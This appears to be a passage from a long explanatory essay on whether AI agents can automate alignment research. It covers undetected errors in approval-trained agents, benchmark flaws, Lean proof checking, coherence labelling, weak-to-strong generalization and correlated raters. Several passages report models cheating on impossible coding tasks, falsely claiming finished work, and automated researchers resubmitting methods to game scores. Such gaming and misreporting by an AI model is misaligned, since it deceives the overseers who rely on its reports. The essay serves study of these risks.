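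The four researchers are concerned with an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong, and whose error neither people nor agents have noticed. They set aside the possibility that an agent sabotages the research or that everyone fails to find a solution and knows it.

They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success. People can supervise some fuzzy tasks well. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the result is systematically flawed.

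One such task is deciding what honesty tests reveal about a very capable agent. Developers can't put the agent in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they have to infer its behaviour from safer tests. In the early stages of the plan, people make most of these inferences. Later, agents propose new methods and measures while people read the results, much as a funding body reads reports from the researchers it pays. If an agent proposes a flawed measure of honesty, the flaw affects all the research that uses the measure.

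Human researchers also make undetected errors, but the paper gives five reasons why agents' errors may be harder to catch. Training agents on approval concentrates their errors among those that reviewers miss, as with the 200 errors. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being watched. Copies of an agent share weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training data, so they are more likely to make the same errors. Agents can write more papers than people can read carefully. Finally, aligning a superhuman system may require arguments that people cannot follow.

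The evidence for these reasons is uneven. The paper cites developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These tests show that recent models produced deceptive work, but the developers caught it. The paper also accepts that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Unfamiliar mistakes might even help reviewers in some cases, since Shi and colleagues' comparison suggests that people may notice errors a second model would miss.

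### Ten correct papers and one wrong conclusion

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper it relies on is right. The AISI researchers imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter.

Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of scheming before anyone tests it. Each paper reports one test, which an honest agent always passes. If the shared theory is true, each test catches a scheming agent two times in three. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, in which case none of the tests can catch a scheming agent. Taking this into account, each paper correctly reports that its test would catch a scheming agent 60% of the time (0.9 × 2/3).

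The agent passes all ten tests. Someone who treats them as independent calculates that a scheming agent would do this with probability 0.4^10, or about one in 9,500. The probability that the agent is scheming then appears to be

0.2 × 0.4^10 / (0.2 × 0.4^10 + 0.8) ≈ 0.0026%

or about one in 38,000. But a scheming agent would pass all ten tests whenever the theory is false, which has a 10% chance, and would hardly ever pass them all otherwise. The right calculation is

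0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

or about one in 41. The assessment is wrong by a factor of more than 900, although nobody made a mistake in any of the papers. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at 2.4%. A single test that didn't depend on the theory, and that also caught 60% of scheming agents, would reduce it to 1.0% if the agent passed.

In practice nobody knows the 10%, and people may not know that the papers share an assumption. The links can also be more complicated than in this example. If the new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once. Safety engineers have proposed mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which the AISI researchers think may help. An agent could also pick a few key papers for people to combine, but they would then have to trust its choice.

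### Science runs on the same judgement

If this reasoning is sound, it seems to imply that science is unreliable too. Scientists share misconceptions, defend them, sometimes have money at stake, and need reviewers' approval to publish. Yet physicists have produced quantum mechanics and general relativity, so these conditions can't be enough to make a body of work unreliable.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* accepts both that scientists' judgement has often been poor and that science has made progress. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, although they had little evidence for it. Experiments and a better theory eventually forced them to give it up. Such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in much of physics, and less well in psychology, where they are harder to verify.

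Alignment researchers can't rely on correction of this kind, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Yudkowsky similarly argues in his list for MIRI that developers can't train an AI system by letting it fail a thousand times at something that could end in catastrophe.

Research by AI agents also differs from earlier science in its pace. Eighteen years passed between Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment, which found no sign of the aether, and Einstein's special theory of relativity. AI agents can produce research much faster than scientists could then, and reviewers who have to keep up will catch fewer mistakes. Scientists write to persuade too, but developers have repeatedly adjusted a language model's weights to make its outputs more acceptable to human judges.

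These replies answer the objection by narrowing the argument. When an AI system writes a program or forecasts tomorrow's rain, people soon find out whether it was right, and a shared misconception won't last long. The argument is stronger where feedback is slow or rare, or where the first serious failure can't be undone. Even ordinary feedback helps only if it reaches the developer. A man who follows a chatbot's bad tax advice may give the answer a good rating and learn of the mistake from the tax office two years later.

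### Failures that somebody can measure

Some recent evidence suggests that developers can repair many faults without asking people to judge each repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in smaller models. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hiding uncertainty, all of which sceptics expect from training on approval.

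Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). They never saw the test questions. Each score was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the new method closed, so a rise from 40% to 70% counted as half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so it was zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

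Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also reduced each fault on a benchmark the agents hadn't known about, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct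 comparison.

In another experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours they closed 65% of the gap on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is some evidence that a weaker system can help correct a stronger one, at least when both sides of the comparison use the same measure.

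These results count against any version of the sceptical argument that assumes a model's inherited faults are permanent. They don't refute the AISI researchers. Chen and colleagues cite the AISI paper to explain that their own task is safer because benchmarks fixed in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, decide whether a method works. They first titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

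People still had to decide which faults to measure and whether the benchmarks measured them. If they overlooked a kind of dishonesty because they all found it acceptable, the agents would have had no score for it to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. A monitor also confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

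Carlsmith hopes automated researchers can also test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI, including scalable oversight. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. This could shorten the time between finding a fault and repairing it, but someone would first have to recognise the examples as failures.

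## The case for anchoring AI in outcomes or consistency instead

Chen and colleagues' agents could repair faults in other models without a person approving each change, because fixed benchmarks scored their attempts. Some researchers want to go further and replace human opinion as the final check with measurable results, the consistency of a model's own answers, or a model's capacity to learn more than its teachers know. Each proposal still relies on people for some of the work, and mistakes in that work can make the outputs wrong.

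### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, meaning that raters usually judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences. If a doctor thinks a chatbot's diet plan looks sensible, the chatbot learns from her opinion, whether or not the diet improves anyone's health. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits performance, because a system can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They want rewards to come from measurements of the environment, such as heart rates, exam results and energy consumption.

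Go is a good example of the ceiling. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program whose development Silver led, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators took for a mistake, and it won the game. If AlphaGo had learned from professionals' ratings of each move, it would have learned to avoid that one. Silver's ambition extends beyond games. According to Physics World, he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI the knowledge people already have leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

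Go has a fixed rule for who has won, but most goals have no such rule for success. For a user who wants to get fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Someone has to choose that combination, and an agent could raise the step count without improving the user's fitness, for example by persuading her to strap the counter to her dog. Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback adjust the reward, so the system would still depend on her judgement. After a month of exercise she can report how she feels, which makes her judgement better informed than one made in advance, but she can still be wrong about what made her feel better. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal doesn't yet explain how to make such an agent safe.

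### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematics is probably the best case for outcomes. For centuries, mathematicians decided by consensus whether a result was true (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). Lean, a programming language for writing statements and their proofs, lets a program check the proofs instead. The program accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. A model trained on the results of these checks therefore gains nothing from a convincing but invalid argument.

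On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

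OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). These 17 are 2.4% of the release, but that isn't an error rate, because readers had barely started. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). He is mainly worried about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean. Mathematicians still have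 to check those themselves, and some can't. One who tried to read the paper on a favourite problem told a colleague that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to prove that her shop never makes a loss. She writes that r − c is at least zero for any revenue r and cost c, and she declares r and c to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean will accept a proof of this because its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the shop never makes a loss.

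The gap between statement and meaning has already caused confusion over a famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Its agents took 88 hours to find it, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). But the proof covers versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, and most people who mention the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without one. Someone who heard only that Lean had verified "the Navier–Stokes proof" could easily think OpenAI had solved the problem without an outside force.

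The Lean code was also not a faithful translation of the paper that came with it, as Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). In one lemma, for example, the accompanying paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. So the written proof could be wrong even though Lean verified the code. The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a mathematician who builds on that lemma as the paper states it would be relying on something that Lean hasn't checked.

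A defender of outcomes can reply that Lean leaves people much less to check. To trust a formal theorem, they need to read its statement and the definitions it uses, but the computer can check the proof, even if it runs to hundreds of pages. This helps only if people can see the statement. At the end of October, OpenAI was still withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, so outsiders had nothing to check.

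People also have to judge what a proof is worth. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish. Lean also can't check whether a result is new. After an earlier release of ten results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

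### People write the tests

Few tasks have a checker as strict as Lean, so developers more often score a model's work against an answer key or a set of tests, which people also write. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how often experts make mistakes in this work. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a program scores the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After further checks by people, Epoch released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong.

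Software tests have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review of 138 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

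That figure applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because a good model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. In one of them, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three faults but the description covered only one.

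If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside information, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had reached 80.9%. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests needed a parameter that the description didn't require, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A program correctly recorded that the tests passed, but the pass was partly evidence of memory.

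OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. Some tests are too strict, but others check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers judged that checking too little was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

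Tests that check too little are especially dangerous in training, because training rewards whatever lets incorrect programs pass. The danger grows as tasks get harder. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's programs are correct, about 5% of those that pass are wrong (0.025/0.525). If only 10% are correct because the task is harder, 31% of those that pass are wrong (0.045/0.145).

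These audits count against treating a test as the anchor. When engineers and a test disagreed, OpenAI accepted the engineers' verdict, so the engineers were the anchor and the test was a check that cost less to run. Models helped, because their repeated failures led reviewers to the bad problems and agents inspected the code. But in the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while the review that relied mainly on agents flagged 200.

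Still, test writers have advantages over raters. They can spend days on one test and then use it on a million outputs, while a rater might spend three minutes on each answer. Outsiders can also inspect a test for faults, and if someone finds one, developers can correct every score that depended on it, which they can't do with a rater's impressions.

### Labels that predict each other

Many questions have answers that can't be checked by a proof or a test. For these, a developer might look for the answers that fit together best, on the theory that a model has already learned a good deal about truth from its training text and only needs prompting to apply it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried this without giving the model any correct labels, using a method called *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM).

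It starts with a *pretrained* model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training on people's ratings or examples. The task is to label claims as true or false, or to say which of two answers is better. ICM gives each set of labels a score:

U = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions)

The first part, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability, is high if the model could guess each label from the others. The number α sets how much weight this gets relative to the second part, which penalizes contradictions such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without that penalty, the search can end up giving every example the same label, which makes the labels very predictable but useless.

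Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It labels a few examples, typically eight, at random.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. It changes labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. It keeps the new set if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it usually goes back, though early in the search it sometimes accepts a worse set so as not to get stuck.

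The search can revisit examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels and compared these models with others trained on labels from people or from the benchmark.

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
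|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Benchmark's answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics (GSM8K) | Benchmark's answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | Writers' own reports | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | One person's rating per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |

People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so ICM drew out an ability that human raters could not have taught the model. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the chatbot Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model that had learned from ICM labels. On average, this version did about as well as one whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's human ratings. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

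Measuring these results still depends on human judgement. The correct answers for Alpaca were the majority vote of four people, so ICM's score of 68.0% means only that it came closer to that vote than one person's ratings did, not that it found better answers than the four people. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored the chatbots. Only the blog posts provided a fact that didn't depend on a rater's opinion, and the writers had reported that fact about themselves.

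A more basic objection is that falsehoods can also be coherent. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods that look for logical consistency often find something other than knowledge, because many features of a text are consistent. Wen and colleagues think mutual predictability addresses this. It rules out arbitrary patterns, but it can't rule out a mistaken theory that many people have written about.

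In a hypothetical case, a model has read only physics from 1880, when most physicists believed in the aether, and is given 100 claims about light. It predicts each claim's label from the rest with probability 0.95 if the labels follow the aether theory, and 0.90 if they follow the truth. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction. ICM would select the aether labels because their log probabilities sum to −5.1 (100 × ln 0.95), compared with −10.5 (100 × ln 0.90) for the true labels.

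The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that current models do better than this, since the benchmark tests common misconceptions and ICM mostly avoided them. But people have already corrected those misconceptions in print, and the model may have been trained on the corrections. It would have no corrections to learn from if nobody had noticed the mistake. Peer prediction, which pays raters according to how well their reports fit other raters' reports, has a similar weakness.

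A few outside facts could help choose between coherent stories. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a guard against overfitting, where a model fits a small set of labels so closely that it does badly on new cases. On this view, developers start with some correct labels and prefer the explanation of them that the pretrained model rates most probable. The paper therefore calls the full method semi-supervised. In the physics example, the result of Michelson and Morley's experiment would be a useful label, but someone would have had to run the experiment.

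Coherence also can't reveal a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues made up a reader who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at picking the poem in each pair that this reader would prefer.

### Judges that follow written principles

In *constitutional AI*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write down what people want as a list of principles, and a model decides which of two answers follows them better. These choices replace many of the human ratings used to train a reward model. Principles are easier to inspect than ratings. If a principle turns out to favour long answers, critics can point to the sentence responsible and developers can change it. A rater's preference for long answers is harder to trace because it is spread over thousands of choices that she never had to explain.

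But someone has to write the principles, and in practice it has mostly been the company that sells the model. The researchers chose the first list themselves, fairly informally, and said that a wider group should take part in future. Consulting more people would help with questions of value but may help less with questions of fact. A principle such as "prefer the more accurate answer" is hard to dispute, but the judge still has to work out which answer is more accurate.

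Someone also has to check how the model interprets the principles. Suppose one principle requires honesty, and a chatbot describes a pension fund accurately without mentioning its high fees. One judge might call this honest because every sentence is true, while another might call it misleading. Wen and colleagues suggest that ICM could identify which answers follow a principle without using human labels, but they add that people would still need to confirm that the model interprets the principle as intended.

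A model that has already learned from human ratings may repeat their faults when it judges outputs. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o label the Alpaca pairs, a model trained on its labels reached 65.2%, almost the same as one trained on human ratings (65.5%). They suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit how well it judges. Adding more AI judges will help less if they make the same mistakes.

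### Students that outperform their teachers

Developers might accept imperfect labels if a capable model could learn from them without learning their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by letting a small model stand in for human raters. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples and trained a much stronger model on those labels. Their measure was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

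(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If a teacher is right 70% of the time and its student reaches 75%, but would have reached 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered 25% of the possible gain over the teacher. With a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. This required changing the training to let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the teacher's. Training only on the teacher's labels recovered less of the gain.

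A student can become more accurate than the teacher whose labels it learns from. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 answers as right or wrong and makes 300 mistakes. If the mistakes have no pattern, the best simple rule for predicting the labels is the correct one, which matches 700 of them. A student that learns this rule will outperform its teacher. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as the raters' tendency to approve wrong answers that cite a study, training will favour a rule that reproduces them.

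Burns and colleagues found that their strongest student models imitated the teacher's mistakes less than smaller students did. But in separate tests with artificial errors, some easy to imitate and others random, the pattern of the mistakes mattered a great deal, as well as their number. They also warned that human errors might be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors, because strong models are trained on so much human writing. If so, experiments that use small models as teachers make human supervision look better than it is.

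Later theory helps to explain when a student improves. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) argues that the improvement grows with the student's disagreement with its teacher. For a class of problems in which the student predicts a number, the result is roughly

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

where each term is an average squared difference. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the disagreement is zero and the formula promises no improvement. Disagreement isn't good in itself, however. The result assumes that the right answer is among those the student can represent, and that the student has fitted the teacher's labels as closely as it can. A student that disagreed at random would just be wrong more often.

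Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe three ways the student can gain in simple models. It can avoid fitting noise that the teacher fitted, it can have a built-in preference for solutions closer to the right one, or it can learn the easy part of a task from the teacher and supply the hard part from its own earlier training. In the third case, the two have complementary knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and found that such knowledge plays a crucial part in the improvement. None of these mechanisms would lead the student to drop a mistake that its teacher makes consistently and that its own training also supports.

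In all of these experiments the researchers had the correct answers, so they could tell when a student's disagreement was an improvement. People who supervise a system more capable than themselves often won't have those answers. If such a system rejects its supervisors' view that two drugs are safe together, the disagreement alone won't show whether the system or its supervisors are wrong. A clinical trial could answer the question, though someone would have to decide which side effects to look for.

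## Do errors cancel when many judgements are combined?

Developers usually collect several ratings of an output, or train on thousands of ratings from many people, and hope that the mistakes offset each other. Combining ratings cancels most of the random error but not the errors that raters share, so the reliability of the result depends largely on how much of the raters' error is random and how much is shared.

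### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785. His jury theorem, which Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, extends to judges who may abstain, makes four assumptions:

1. There are two possible answers, and each judge votes for one.
2. Every judge has the same probability p of choosing the right one.
3. p is greater than one half.
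4. The judges err independently, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

If these hold, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For an odd number of judges n, it is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 9 is right about 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

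Nobody in that group of 101 is a good judge, so the theorem appeals to anyone who has many cheap raters and few experts. But when each judge is wrong more often than right, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 9 is right 27% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 only 2%.

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed, though independence is harder to give up. Karge recounts later work showing that judges can differ in ability, as long as their average accuracy is above one half, and that there can be more than two possible answers.

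Errors can also cancel in numerical estimates. At a country fair, the statistician Francis Galton found that the median of nearly 800 guesses at the weight of an ox came within 1% of the truth. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains that individual errors cancel in this way when the guesses are independent and fall symmetrically around the right answer.

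### Effective votes

Raters seldom err independently, because they read the same websites, work from the same instructions and take the same shortcuts when tired. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a formula from survey statistics to measure how much this reduces the benefit of combining their judgements.

Let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If one judge's error has variance σ², the average of n judges' errors has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

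effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 count as about 2.1 independent judges (9/4.2). As more judges are added, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a very large group of such judges counts as fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

| Judges | Effective votes, ρ = 0 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.1 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.4 |
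|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 101 | 101 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

The formula measures how much averaging reduces scatter. It doesn't give the probability that the majority is right, which also depends on how accurate the judges are and on which questions they get wrong together.

Suppose a group decides each question by majority vote, and its judges vote independently on any given question. On 90% of questions, each judge has a 70% chance of being right. The other 10% involve a common misconception, and each judge has only a 30% chance of being right. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on the 90% and wrong on the 10%.

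A developer can't tell from the vote margin which questions involve a misconception, because about 70% of the group votes for the wrong answer on those questions, the same share that votes for the right answer on ordinary ones. If the developer convened twenty committees of 101 people as a safeguard, they would almost certainly all return the same wrong answer to a question involving a misconception.

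Even a small correlation between judges' errors limits how much a group gains from adding more judges. Across the whole set of questions, each judge is right 66% of the time, and the correlation between two judges' errors is only about 0.064. With that correlation, a group of any size is equivalent to at most about 16 independent judges. Fifteen independent judges with 66% accuracy would reach the right majority about 90% of the time, which is roughly where the large group's accuracy levels off.

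### When agreement is a warning

*Too good to be true*, a 2016 paper by Lachlan Gunn and colleagues, showed that additional agreement can make a conclusion less likely to be true. One of their examples is a police line-up. Witnesses often make mistakes, so if every witness picks the same man, something about the line-up may have pointed them to him.

The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose raters choose between answers A and B, each of which is right half the time. Raters are independently right 70% of the time, but on 5% of questions a software bug records every vote as a vote for A. If n raters all appear to choose A, the probability that A is right is

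(0.95 × 0.7^n + 0.05) / (0.95 × (0.7^n + 0.3^n) + 0.10)

When three votes all agree, the chance that they are correct is 83%. With ten it falls to 61%, and with twenty to 50%, because twenty fallible raters would hardly ever all agree unless the bug had occurred. Assuming the votes were independent would give 99.98% for ten.

Now suppose that one of the ten votes is for B. That vote is probably mistaken, but it rules out the bug, so the other nine votes are real and A is right with probability 99.9%.

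Unanimity is a warning only when a shared cause produces more agreement than honest judgement would. A bug does this, and an instruction that gives away the expected answer might too. In the misconception example, by contrast, nine judges who all agree are right about 90% of the time, and more unanimous votes would barely change that figure.

A developer has to know how much agreement to expect before they can notice too much. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate this for independent advisers of equal accuracy. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority will be right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet in about 61% of cases, each side will have at least two advisers. If a panel splits much less often than this, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, some of its members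 probably err together. Sasahara and colleagues call the shortfall in disagreement a "dissent deficit".

Their calculation also applies to people who put a medical question to several chatbots and get conflicting answers. If each adviser is less than 80% accurate, a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. At 70% accuracy, this happens with fourteen or more advisers. A narrow split should lower the user's confidence, though it doesn't mean that voting has failed. If fourteen advisers with 70% accuracy divide 8 to 6, the majority is right 84.5% of the time, exactly as often as two advisers who agree.

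### When judges see each other's answers

People's judgements may start out independent but not stay so. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts such as the population density of Switzerland. The students sat in groups of twelve, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some learned nothing about the others' guesses, some saw the group's average and some saw every guess. When students saw the others' guesses, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's estimate did not get reliably better.

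Individuals can become more accurate even when the group's mean doesn't. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 120 and 150. The mean guess is 120, and the average error is about 27. If everyone moves to 120, the average error falls to 20, but the mean is as wrong as before, and the spread that might have made an observer cautious is gone. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an online estimation game with groups of six, in which the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 (on a scale of 0 to 100) as players saw each other's answers. A fall like this doesn't by itself show that the group's combined estimate improved.

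Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017 that social influence can also make group estimates more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online, most of whom made estimates in networks of 40 and then revised them twice after seeing other people's answers. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate. People whose first guesses were better tended to revise them less, so the others' estimates moved closer to the truth. In centralised networks, where everyone saw the same person's answer, the result depended on whether that person was right.

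Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to explain the conflicting results. They found that the effect of a network's structure depends on how the first guesses are distributed. Suppose again that the right answer is 100. If five people guess 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, their mean is exactly right. If everyone then moves halfway towards the person who said 120, the mean rises to 110. But if they guess 70, 80, 90, 100 and 660, the mean is 200, and moving halfway towards the person who said 90 brings it down to 145. A single influential person will probably help this second group, since four of the five are closer to the truth than the mean is.

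Influence is most harmful when the crowd is already biased. People then move towards the most common answers, so their estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that this can look like agreement, and proposes giving more weight to people who resist influence, on the theory that they are more likely to know the answer. This might work for estimating the weight of an ox, but when the question is about a popular conspiracy theory, the people who resist influence may be its believers.

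Raters who compare chatbot answers usually work alone, which protects them from each other's influence. But if they all read the same fluent argument for a wrong answer, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, that argument can influence all of them, much like the one person everyone can see in a centralised network.

### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

AI raters' work is more like judging news than judging oxen. In 2021 Jennifer Allen and colleagues took 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. On Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans rated 20 articles each, seeing only the headline and the opening sentence. The researchers averaged the ratings of small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. These averages matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched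 each other.

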